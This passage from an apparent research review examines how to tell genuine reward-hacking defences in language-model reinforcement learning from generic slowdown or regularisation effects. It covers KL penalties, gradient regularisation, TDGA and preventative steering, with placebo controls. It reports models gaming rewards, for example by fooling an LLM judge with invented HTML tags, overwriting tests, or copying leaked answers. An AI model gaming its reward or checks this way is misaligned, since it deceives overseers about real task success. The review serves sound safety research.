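If $\gamma$ equals $\varepsilon$, the first gradient cancels and only $g_2$ remains. Apart from the scaling of the small step, this is sharpness-aware minimisation. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to help supervised models generalise, by training for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. Researchers have since used it for pre-training language models and for reinforcement learning in games and continuous control. Ackermann and colleagues believe they are the first to apply gradient regularisation to the reinforcement learning of language models, so there is still little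 evidence about its effect on reward hacking.

Their clearest test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with rewards from either a rule that checks the final answer or another language model acting as judge. Without regularisation, models learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows the share of test problems that the models really solved.

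| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The first two rows show that gradient regularisation raised accuracy under the rule for both models. This is evidence against reduced learning as the explanation for its effect, because merely slowing training should have lowered accuracy, as the KL penalty did for the smaller model.

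Gradient regularisation's advantage over KL is less certain. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks, and their gradient-regularised runs used a higher learning rate. They report trying both learning rates with gradient regularisation and with no penalty, but not with KL. They did tune the penalties on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where a 3B model's answers beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with KL and 44.2% with no penalty. For a 1.5B model, gradient regularisation led KL by only 1.6 points.

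### Reference resets

A KL penalty can itself lead training to flat optima if the developer regularly resets the reference model. In these experiments, the program replaced $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the current model, usually every 200 steps, so the penalty started again from zero. Ackermann and colleagues tracked this process in a one-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error fell with it. They argue that each stage between resets ends in a flat region where the reward model is accurate, and the next stage starts from there.

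Resets might instead help simply because they weaken the penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ stages is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\tilde R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original starting model. A single stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$ has the same optimum. Ackermann and colleagues checked this possibility by training with weaker constant penalties and with a penalty that declined as $\beta/k$. The declining penalty did better than the constant ones, but neither matched the resets. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1B Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but made no real difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.5% and 82.0%).

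A weaker penalty is therefore not the whole explanation. It is unclear whether flatness is the cause, because the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's error all decline together as each stage settles.

These summarisation runs follow a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 study of overoptimisation, in which a strong "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward. At the time, the proxy was usually a learned reward model and the standard defence was a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Developers now rely heavily on rule-based rewards. For tasks with these rewards, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped the KL penalty in 2025, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. Newer regularisers have also improved on the KL penalty. At the same KL distance from the starting model, resets reached a higher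 gold score than any constant penalty tested, so they did more than stop training early.

### Effects on unwanted generalisation

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured how much regularisers limit learning from the training data as well as how much misalignment they prevent. They studied emergent misalignment rather than reward hacking, but the problem of selectivity is the same. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. They then counted misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which a defence should prevent, and harmful answers within the training subject, which show how much the model still learned from the data. The table gives the results for medicine at different strengths of a KL penalty.

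| KL strength | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Harmful answers within medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

A penalty strength of 0.03 nearly halved the unwanted generalisation and left learning within the subject intact. At 0.1, the penalty removed 92% of the unwanted generalisation and 31% of the learning. Stronger penalties blocked almost all of both. A generic penalty can therefore be quite selective, but only within a narrow range. Testing a single strength could mislead a researcher, because the penalty appears to do little at 0.01 and to prevent learning at 1.0. Each figure comes from a single run. The protection may also be fragile, since Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without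 the penalty brought the misalignment back.

The KL penalty interfered more with harmless learning when the task departed further from what the model already did. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators' meanings were swapped. With ordinary fine-tuning it scored 30% to 38% on three versions of this task, but with a KL penalty of 0.1 it scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training. A KL penalty opposes an unusual rule that the developer wants in the same way as it opposes an unusual trick. On questions in Faroese, the penalty did no harm and the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6%. An "evil" steering vector, which is unrelated to Faroese, also raised the score. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a 3B model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty of 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a penalty of 1.0.

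Another regulariser, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the trained model's activations and the original model's. It barely changed misalignment or learning across a hundredfold range of strengths. The penalty may have been too weak, but the result is a reason not to treat all regularisers as interchangeable.

Kaczér and colleagues also ran something close to a placebo control. One of their defences mixes 5% of harmless examples into the training data. They compared randomly chosen examples with examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, after filtering out refusals. In the medical runs, random examples cut misaligned answers from 19.8% to 4.4%, and selected examples cut them to 1.5%. Random examples therefore achieved about 84% of the reduction that selected examples did, and 94% in the legal runs. On a 32B model with legal data,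 random examples did slightly better than selected ones. Most of the protection came from adding harmless data of any kind, though selection did make the smaller model's answers more coherent.

### What this means for attribution

In the GSM8K experiment with a judge and the 1.5B model, gradient regularisation finished 66 percentage points above the untreated run, and an untuned KL penalty finished 54 points above it. If a steering vector or an inoculation prompt had produced the same 66-point gain, comparing it with the untreated run would have shown very little about why it worked, because a constraint unrelated to the hack could have produced most of the gain.

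A study that credits the content of an intervention therefore needs to include a properly tuned generic regulariser. A fair comparison tunes both methods over a similar number of settings, uses the same rule to choose among them, and evaluates the methods at equal task performance. In the LeetCode environment, a study would have to test KL penalties stronger than the one already used in the untreated runs.

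KL regularisation is a weak baseline when the hack is common before training, and gradient regularisation is a weak one when the hack is not fragile. Comparing a targeted method with both makes it less likely that the method wins only because the baseline was unsuited to the hack.

A steering vector that clearly beats a tuned KL penalty could still be working only as a better generic regulariser. Gradient regularisation beat KL in most of these experiments without any information about the hack. Ruling out a generic effect requires a placebo control. A tie with KL also leaves the mechanism uncertain, because the vector could still work through its direction. But a tie does mean that the developer could have used the simpler penalty in that environment and done as well.

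## Learning less: slower training that looks like mitigation

Hacking often starts late in training, so an intervention that only slows learning can produce a model that has learned the task but not yet the hack.

### A worked example

Suppose that in an untreated run, task accuracy levels off at step 60, hacking starts at step 90 and training ends at step 200, so the final model hacks. Now suppose an intervention makes the model learn at 0.4 times the speed and has no other effect. Everything happens 2.5 times as late, so accuracy levels off at step 150 and hacking would start at step 225. Training still ends at step 200, so the final model has full accuracy and doesn't hack.

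| Learning speed | Accuracy levels off | Hacking starts | Result at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 60 | step 90 | Full accuracy, hacking |
| 0.5 | step 120 | step 180 | Full accuracy, hacking has begun |
| 0.4 | step 150 | step 225 | Full accuracy, no hacking |
| 0.3 | step 200 | step 300 | Full accuracy just reached, no hacking |
| 0.2 | step 300 | step 450 | Partial accuracy, no hacking |

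Any speed from 0.30 (60/200) to just under 0.45 (90/200) gives a perfect result. Tuning makes the problem worse, because a researcher who tries several strengths of an intervention and keeps the one with the highest accuracy and the least hacking will tend to choose a strength that puts the speed in this range, even if the intervention only slows learning.

Real training is less regular, but the onset of hacking still shifts with settings that contain no information about the hack. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems, in 325 runs that each had one of two loopholes. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers hack. For the same starting model, it changed with the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and the order of the problems. Hacking began earlier with more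 answers per prompt or with problems ordered from easy to hard. They also used a simulator to search for orders that delay the onset, and found some that let the model train 96.6% longer on the same problems before it. If a study compared the original order with one of these and ended between their onsets, it would find a large fall in hacking that came only from reordering the problems.

Researchers often compare interventions after the same number of training steps. *From Rebound to Remedy*, for example, gave every treatment 200 steps at the same learning rate. This keeps the training budget equal, but the models may have learned different amounts by the end.

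### Comparing runs at equal learning

If an intervention changes only the speed of learning, the treated model at step $t$ has the same task performance and hacking rate as the untreated model at some other step $\varphi(t)$. In the worked example $\varphi(t) = 0.4t$, but the speed could also vary during training. The matched-progress comparison plots the hacking rate against task performance instead of against steps. Because the same $\varphi(t)$ applies to both measures, a treated run that differs only in speed lies on the untreated run's curve, although it may not reach the end of it. If the treated run lies clearly below that curve, with less hacking at the same task performance, the intervention did more than change the speed.

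The comparison can't distinguish slower training from a lasting defence against hacking in the case that matters most, when the treated model ends with full accuracy and no hacking. Between steps 60 and 90, the untreated model in the example has full accuracy and doesn't hack, so all these steps fall on a single point of the plot. The slowed run ends at this point because its step 200 corresponds to step 80 of the untreated run, and a model with a lasting defence would end there too.

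A researcher can test whether slower learning explains the absence of hacking by comparing how fast the two models learn early in training, while accuracy is still rising. If the untreated model makes half of its gain by step 30 and the treated model by step 75, the treated model is learning at 0.4 times the speed. If the treatment only slows learning, hacking that began at step 90 in the untreated run should begin at 90/0.4, or step 225, in the treated run. The researcher should continue the treated run well past that step, ideally to step 500, which is equivalent to the full 200 steps of the untreated run. If hacking still hasn't appeared, uniform slowdown is not the explanation. Wong and colleagues did a simpler version of this check when they doubled the length of their runs on easier problems.

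An intervention can keep a run below the untreated curve without permanently preventing hacking, if it delays the hack but not other learning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with the correct answer in the prompt, and in some runs replaced the answer with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12. With the plain answer, the model earned nearly full reward within a few steps. It took longer when the hint contained more operations, but ended close to full reward with every version. A harder hint presumably slows the hack without slowing ordinary mathematics, so such a run could stay below the untreated curve for a long time and still end up hacking. Researchers therefore need the matched-progress comparison, longer training, and a placebo to test whether the intervention's content matters.

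### Measuring progress

A matched-progress comparison needs a measure of how much the model has learned. Training reward is unsuitable because hacks raise it. The main alternatives, each of which can mislead, are the task score with the loophole closed, the KL divergence from the starting model, and the size of the weight change.

The task score is the most direct measure of wanted learning, but it may rise too little to measure progress, and it stops being useful once it levels off. It can also fall once the model relies on hacks, so the same score can appear both before and after hacking begins. The researcher then has to compare runs by when each score occurred in training, as well as by the score itself.

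The results in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) illustrate this last problem. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment where a model can overwrite the tests, and compared ordinary GRPO with two KL penalties, each with a weight of 0.05. One was the usual penalty on the model's answers during training. The other, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), applied the penalty to answers written without a system prompt, while the model trained on the task under a prompt describing it as an expert programmer. The table gives the results on new problems under the programmer prompt.

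| Training | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% ± 7.8 |
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| GRPO with PPR | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% ± 0.4 |

The usual penalty eliminated hacking but kept only about 36% of the accuracy gain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it worked largely by preventing useful change, which would make it a real case of reduced learning. PPR kept about 84% of the gain, though it also contains no information about the hack. Two generic penalties with the same nominal weight can therefore allow quite different amounts of learning.

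These accuracy figures are too noisy for a precise comparison. The test set had only 150 problems, and the 3.5-point difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread across PPR runs. Accuracy can also miss large changes in behaviour. Without a system prompt, GRPO raised hacking from 0% to 41.8% but left accuracy unchanged at 43.3%. Even the PPR result could partly reflect slower learning, because it compares models only at the end of training. An earlier checkpoint of the untreated model might also have had about 44% accuracy and little hacking.

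The KL divergence from the starting model usually continues to rise after the task score levels off. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one model with the answer in the prompt and another without it. The KL divergence rose similarly in both, although only one of them learned to hack. This similarity is partly an advantage, since a measure of progress should not depend on whether the model hacks. But it also means two models can have the same KL divergence from the starting model after learning very different things.

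Hacking can still contribute to the divergence, especially if the hack was rare before training. Measuring the divergence on prompts without the loophole reduces this problem. KL is also a poor measure of progress when the intervention is a KL penalty, because the penalty directly limits the divergence used to measure how much the model has learned.

The size of the weight change is easy to record, but it is an imprecise measure of learning, because two changes of the same size can have very different effects on the model's answers. The size also depends on the directions of the training steps. A hundred steps of length 1 move the weights a distance of 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are random. Researchers should therefore record both the length of each step and the distance from the start, and use them together with the task score and the KL divergence.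 If treated and untreated runs still differ in hacking when matched on all of these measures, slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

Random variation complicates all these comparisons. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of hacking in code generation, reports ten runs that had the intervention's weight set to zero and differed only in their random seed. Seven ended in hacking, two collapsed, and one counted as "alive and honest", though it passed only 8.3% of the visible tests and none of the full tests. So three of the ten untreated models avoided hacking without solving a single problem, and using one of them as the control run would badly distort the untreated curve.

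### Trusted-direction gradient alignment

There is a serious possibility that trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), a proposed defence against reward hacking, slows learning. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a workshop paper that they call a preliminary study. TDGA restricts each update to directions that the model used when learning from data without a loophole. They reason that a model's updates keep much the same direction while it learns a task, then change direction when it starts to hack.

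A weight matrix $W$ turns a vector of activations $h$ into an output $Wh$. Let $W_0$ be the matrix before training and $W_t$ the matrix at step $t$. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change between them into simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r.$$

Each part responds to one input pattern, $v_i$, and adds a multiple of one direction, $u_i$, to the output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets how strongly it does this. Deng and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues, who found that the first part accounts for much of the improvement from reinforcement learning and changes roughly linearly during training.

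To see whether the leading output directions turned during training, they compared them at steps 20 and 80, in a clean run and in a run that hacked. For a single direction, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction stayed the same and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For several directions, they averaged the canonical correlations, which measure how much two subspaces overlap. The clean run's average similarity was around 0.8 in nearly all types of weight matrix, and the hacking run's was roughly 0.2 lower. In the layers that changed most, the hacking run's similarity sometimes fell below 0.1. Comparing the first five directions instead of one gave slightly lower values for both runs, but the gap remained.

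This is a correlation, and part of it could come from speed. Suppose, as a simplification, that each run moves a distance of 1 by step 20 and then a distance $m$ at right angles to its earlier path by the later step. The similarity between its total changes at the two steps is then $1/\sqrt{1+m^2}$. A similarity of 0.8 gives $m = 0.75$ and 0.6 gives $m = 1.33$, so the hacking run could show the larger turn just by moving 1.8 times as far after step 20. Learning any new behaviour, including a harmless one, might also turn the direction. A useful control would be to switch a clean run to a different task partway through and measure the turn.

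TDGA obtains its trusted directions from a short period of supervised training on clean data. It applies an SVD to the resulting change in each weight matrix and keeps the first $K$ output directions as the columns of a matrix $U$. Each direction receives a weight proportional to its singular value:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma_j}.$$

During reinforcement learning, the program replaces the gradient $G$ of each matrix with

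$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^\top G, \qquad \Lambda = \operatorname{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K).$$

The product $U^\top G$ gives the component of the gradient along each trusted direction. The matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies each component by its weight, and $U$ turns the result back into a gradient for the full matrix. The method discards the rest of the gradient. It does not restrict the input patterns $v_i$, so the model can still learn to respond to new features of a prompt, including a leaked answer.

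### Results

Deng and colleagues borrowed a loophole from Wang and colleagues, who put the correct answer before each mathematics question, disguised as a problem number. A model can earn full reward by copying that answer. The true reward is the score without the loophole. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 problems and held out 1,498 for evaluation. They also tested gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which both favour flat optima.

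Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. Gradient regularisation and SAM delayed this only slightly. TDGA with one direction had still not reached about 0.9 by step 400. The versions with five and ten directions showed no reward hacking until about step 200. The table gives the true reward at its peak and after one and two epochs.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
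|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs, the models without TDGA could no longer solve problems unless given the hint, while those with TDGA still solved about half without it.

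The table's results may stop just before the protection ends. The training settings give 2,048 samples per step. If these are answers, with eight per prompt, each step covers 256 problems and an epoch lasts about 95 steps. Two epochs would then end near step 190, shortly before the versions with five and ten directions stop being clearly unhacked. This resembles the worked example, in which training ends at a convenient time.

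### How the projection could slow training

Under plain gradient descent, the program multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. A smaller gradient therefore means a smaller step. TDGA shrinks the gradient in two ways: it discards everything outside the trusted directions, and it multiplies what remains by weights that sum to one. If all ten singular values are equal, each weight is 0.1, and

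$$G^{\parallel} = 0.1\,UU^\top G.$$

The model would then move a tenth as fast as it would under an ordinary projection onto the same ten directions. With five equal singular values the factor is 0.2, and with one direction it is 1. When the singular values are unequal, the leading direction is shrunk less and the others more.

This shrinkage does not explain the order of the results well. With one direction the weight is 1, so the weighting causes no slowdown, yet this version delayed hacking the longest. If the gradient is strongest along the first trusted direction, a plain gradient step with ten directions is never longer than one with a single direction. In that case, if step length alone explained the delays, the single-direction version would hack no later than the others.

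The optimiser makes a large difference to this calculation. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$. Apart from a correction early in training, it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient is a tenth as large, $m$ shrinks to a tenth and $\sqrt{v}$ does too, so the step stays almost the same. Adam therefore undoes a uniform factor of 0.1, unless the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters. It also largely restores the length of a step after the projection has discarded most of the gradient.

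Adam does not restore the discarded directions. It also does not remove the emphasis on the leading directions when the singular values differ, because it rescales individual weights rather than whole directions.

This rescaling also interferes with the projection. With one trusted direction $u$, each entry of the projected gradient is a product $u_i w_j$, where $w = G^\top u$. The size of $u_i$ never changes during training, so it cancels in Adam's ratio and only its sign remains. The update then points along the vector of signs of $u$ instead of along $u$. If the entries of $u$ are roughly normally distributed, the cosine similarity between these two vectors is about 0.8. With several trusted directions, the rescaling can push updates outside the trusted subspace. This might help explain why five and ten directions gave weaker protection than one, but the paper doesn't test this. Applying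 the projection after the optimiser's rescaling would avoid the problem.

Deng and colleagues do not name their optimiser, and neither do Wang and colleagues, whose set-up they follow. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a comparable study of reward hacking, lists AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The learning rate also suggests that Deng and colleagues used Adam or a variant. At a rate of $10^{-5}$ and with a gradient of length 1, fifty steps of plain gradient descent would move the model's three billion weights a total distance of at most 0.0005. Adam can move them about 0.5 in a single step. The model learned to hack within about 50 steps of ordinary training, which would be surprising if its weights had moved so little. So the tenfold shrinkage probably had little effect in these experiments. TDGA could still have slowed learning, because steps of normal length achieve less when the useful directions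 are unavailable.

### Weighing the evidence for TDGA

The preserved true reward is good evidence that TDGA does not stop learning altogether. In the runs without TDGA, the true reward rose early and peaked at 0.505 to 0.525, so it must have started lower. A frozen model would have stayed at its starting score, but the TDGA models peaked at 0.522 to 0.541. The paper does not give the starting score as a number, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

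Partial slowdown is harder to rule out. Before it collapsed, ordinary training reached 0.505, close to the level TDGA maintained. A slowed run would also pass through that level and could stay near it for many steps. The best TDGA peak is only 0.036 higher than the ordinary run's 0.505. With one answer to each of 1,498 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.013 from sampling alone. A run that stays near its best level for longer also has more chances to record a high peak by luck. Comparing peaks therefore gives weak evidence that TDGA teaches more mathematics than ordinary training before hacking sets in.

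The timing gives a stricter test of whether a uniform slowdown explains the result. Ordinary training reached the hacking regime in about 50 steps, while TDGA with one direction had not reached it after 400. A uniform slowdown would therefore have to reduce training to less than one eighth of its ordinary speed. But the same TDGA run had a true reward of 0.516 after one epoch, or about 95 steps, which at that speed would equal at most about 12 steps of ordinary training. If ordinary training needed more than about 12 steps to approach its peak true reward, a uniform slowdown cannot explain the result. For five or ten directions, the limit is about 24 steps. The table gives the height of the peak but not the step at which it occurred. An early peak is possible, since models can gain quickly at first by learning the required answer format.

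Even if the data ruled out uniform slowdown, TDGA could still work by delaying the hack more than the task, as a harder hint does. The paper's abstract claims only that the method "delays shortcut exploitation". The results for gradient regularisation and SAM do not exclude a generic effect either, because the paper does not report the strengths it used or any attempt to tune them. Copying a number from the prompt may also be a flat hack, which such penalties can miss.

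The experiments lack three controls that would help decide between these explanations: a random subspace of equal rank, an ordinary run with updates of matched size, and a deliberately slowed run. There appears to be no later version with these controls, and no independent replication. Deng and colleagues mention positive results from updating the trusted directions during training, but give no data.

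| Missing run | Direction of the updates | Size or speed | What it would mean if hacking stayed as low as with TDGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | $K$ random output directions | Same step sizes as TDGA | The choice of directions is unnecessary |
| Matched update size | The ordinary gradient | Same step sizes as TDGA | Smaller updates are enough |
| Slowed training | The ordinary gradient | Several lower learning rates | Slower learning is enough |

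For the random subspace, the program would draw $K$ perpendicular directions for each weight matrix, keep them fixed during the run and use the same weights $\alpha_i$ as TDGA. Matching the step sizes is essential under plain gradient descent. In a matrix with 2,000 output dimensions, ten random directions capture on average only 0.5% of the squared length of a gradient with no preferred direction, or about 7% of its length. Without matching, the model might avoid hacking only because its weights hardly change.

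Random directions may also be so unhelpful that the model learns neither the task nor the hack. The control would then show that the trusted directions help with learning, but not that they keep hacks out. The researcher could add random directions until the model learns the task as quickly as with TDGA, then compare hacking at equal true reward. Because the two runs would no longer have equal rank, this comparison should supplement the equal-rank one.

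For the matched-size run, the program would record how far TDGA moves each weight matrix at every step, then rescale the corresponding step of an ordinary run to that length. It must rescale the update after the optimiser has calculated it, because Adam would largely cancel any rescaling of the gradient. The reverse experiment would scale TDGA's updates up to the size of those in ordinary training. If TDGA still prevents hacking, small steps are not the reason it works.

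The slowed runs could use learning rates of one quarter, one eighth and one sixteenth of the original $10^{-5}$. If training speed scales with the learning rate, hacking should take over at around step 400 in the one-eighth run, so that run and the TDGA runs should both continue well past that step. A lower learning rate can also change what the model learns, so models saved frequently during the ordinary run, before hacking starts, provide a second comparison. All runs should start from the same weights. The paper does not state whether reinforcement learning with TDGA starts from the original model or from the one after supervised training on clean data, and the latter would give TDGA a head start.

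The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. In the *SimHack* experiments, the median onset of hacking differed by an average of 23.5% between groups of five runs with identical settings. TDGA's apparent delay of fourfold to more than eightfold would stand out against this variation. A smaller difference between trusted and random directions might not, so the random-subspace comparison needs more seeds than a test of whether TDGA delays hacking at all.

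## Steering vectors and placebo directions

Unlike TDGA, preventative steering has been tested against random directions. Grant and colleagues found that a random vector gave almost no protection against the "evil" trait, which is strong evidence that the direction matters. Results are more mixed for other traits and for the learning that training is meant to produce. Most of these results come from supervised fine-tuning on personas rather than reinforcement learning with a loophole.

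### How preventative steering works

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this list has 3,584 numbers. A trait vector is a list of the same length that points from ordinary behaviour towards the trait. Grant and colleagues built their "evil" vector with a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once under instructions to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful.
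2. A second model scores both answers for evil from 0 to 100. The program keeps a pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the helpful one scores below 50.
3. For each remaining answer, the program averages the activations over all the answer's tokens.
4. The average for the evil answers minus the average for the helpful answers is the trait vector. Each layer has its own.

During fine-tuning, the program adds the vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at every token position, in this case after the 20th of 28 layers:

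$$\tilde h = h + \varepsilon v.$$

The strength $\varepsilon$ was 2 in the main experiments. The vector stays fixed while training adjusts the weights, and the program removes it before evaluation.

Pushing a model towards evil during training makes it less evil afterwards. The usual explanation is that training compensates for the push. As a simplification, suppose that fitting the training data requires shifting the model's activation towards evil by $av$, where $v$ is the steering vector. Without steering, training produces the whole shift. If steering adds $\varepsilon v$, training produces only $(a - \varepsilon)v$, which remains after the vector is removed. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $a$, the model ends up less evil than it began. Subtracting the vector during training should have the opposite effect and leave a shift of $(a + \varepsilon)v$.

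Measurements after training fit this explanation. Training without steering moved the model's activations 5.7 units towards evil. Training with steering moved them 7.0 units away from it, measured with the vector removed.

The alternative is to train normally and subtract the vector during use, but this can do more damage. In the experiment from *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* that used 1,000 new facts, both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level, but subtracting the vector during use reduced accuracy on the facts to 37%, compared with 79% for preventative steering.

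A trait vector can miss its intended trait if the answers used to compute it don't express that trait. When Grant and colleagues tried to build an evil vector for Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the model's 1,000 answers under the evil instructions were refusals, and none counted as evil. The resulting vector separated refusals from normal answers, and training with it did not protect the model. They then computed a second vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on evil answers written by a different model. This vector reduced evil expression from 90.4 to 42.2. The first vector was effectively an accidental placebo, since it came from a similar procedure but lacked the intended content. It is an imperfect placebo because the two vectors may have differed in length.

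### What a random vector tests

To make the simplest placebo, a researcher draws $d$ numbers from a normal distribution, where $d$ is the length of the activation list, and rescales the result to the trait vector's length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a vector is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. If $\hat u$ is the random direction and $\hat v$ is the trait direction, both of length 1, then the squared components of $\hat u$ along any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each squared component averages $1/d$. Taking $\hat v$ as one of the axes gives

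$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\hat u, \hat v)\big] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{so typically } |\cos(\hat u,\hat v)| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

For $d = 3{,}584$ this is about 0.017, and about 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033. In the compensation model, a random vector therefore shifts the trait only about 1.7% as much as the trait vector does. If a random vector still gives substantial protection, the protection must come from something other than the trait direction.

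A random vector that gives no protection is harder to interpret. It shows that adding a vector of that length isn't always enough to protect the model. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a random vector lies mostly in directions that the model may hardly use. The placebo might therefore fail because it has little effect on later layers, and a vector with equally irrelevant content but a larger effect might still protect the model.

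### Stronger placebos

Other placebos match the trait vector in more than length. The table lists what each placebo shares with the trait vector and which explanation becomes unlikely if that placebo gives no protection.

| Placebo | Shared with the trait vector | Explanation it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Length | Any push of this length protects |
| Random vector matched to activation covariance | Length; favours directions in which activations vary | Any push in directions the model uses protects |
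| Vector from shuffled labels | Length, source texts and method of construction | The texts or the method matter, but the trait doesn't |
| Another trait's vector | Length and a meaningful behaviour | Any push towards a recognisable behaviour protects |
| Reversed trait vector | Length and axis | Any disturbance along this axis protects |

To make the shuffled placebo, the researcher randomly reassigns the "evil" and "helpful" labels among the same answers, then computes the difference between the two group averages. This difference is usually short because both groups now contain about the same mix of answers. Its expected squared length is about $2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations across all answers and $n$ is the number of answers in each group. The researcher therefore has to scale it up to the trait vector's length.

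Stretching creates a problem because shuffled vectors favour the directions in which the answers vary most, and one of those is likely to be the difference between evil and helpful answers. If a share $q$ of the total variance lies along the trait direction, the typical cosine between the shuffled vector and the trait vector is about $\sqrt q$. For $q = 0.2$ that is 0.45, about 27 times the value for a random vector. The sign of the cosine is random, so a shuffled vector might either protect the model or make it more evil. A vector matched to the covariance of the same answers has the same flaw because it is nearly equivalent to a shuffled vector. A researcher can avoid the problem by removing the component along the trait vector before rescaling, or by comparing two random halves of the evil answers with each other.

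A vector for a different trait is a strict placebo, but traits can overlap. For example, the evil vector gives some protection against sycophancy, but this doesn't show that any vector would. This placebo is therefore most informative when it gives no protection.

If the mechanism is specific, reversing the vector should increase the trait, but a test can detect an increase only if the trait score starts well below its maximum. Without steering, evil expression scored 91.7 out of 100 on the data that Grant and colleagues used for most comparisons, so it could hardly rise further. It scored 34.3 on their milder data, which would be much better for testing the reversed vector.

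One of their steered training runs takes about 15 minutes on a single GPU, so a study could train a model of this size with 20 random vectors as placebos in only about five hours.

### Results for random and unrelated vectors

Grant and colleagues tested a random vector and a sycophancy vector, both rescaled to the length of the evil vector. The model trained with the random vector expressed the evil trait 98% as much as the unsteered model, and the model trained with the sycophancy vector expressed it 95% as much. They also trained Qwen3-4B with random vectors on two other traits. The table gives the trait scores after training.

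| Model and trait | No vector | Trait's own vector | Random vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | 91.7 | 33.3 | about 90 | about 87 |
| Qwen3-4B, pirate speech | 95.2 | 2.5 | 89.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, hallucination | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.4 | – |

The evil vector lowered the score by 58 points. With the random vector as the placebo, about 2 of these points are generic and 56 or 57 depend on the direction. With the sycophancy vector as the placebo, about 5 points are generic. For pirate speech, 6 of the 93 points are generic. The hallucination vector had a negligible effect.

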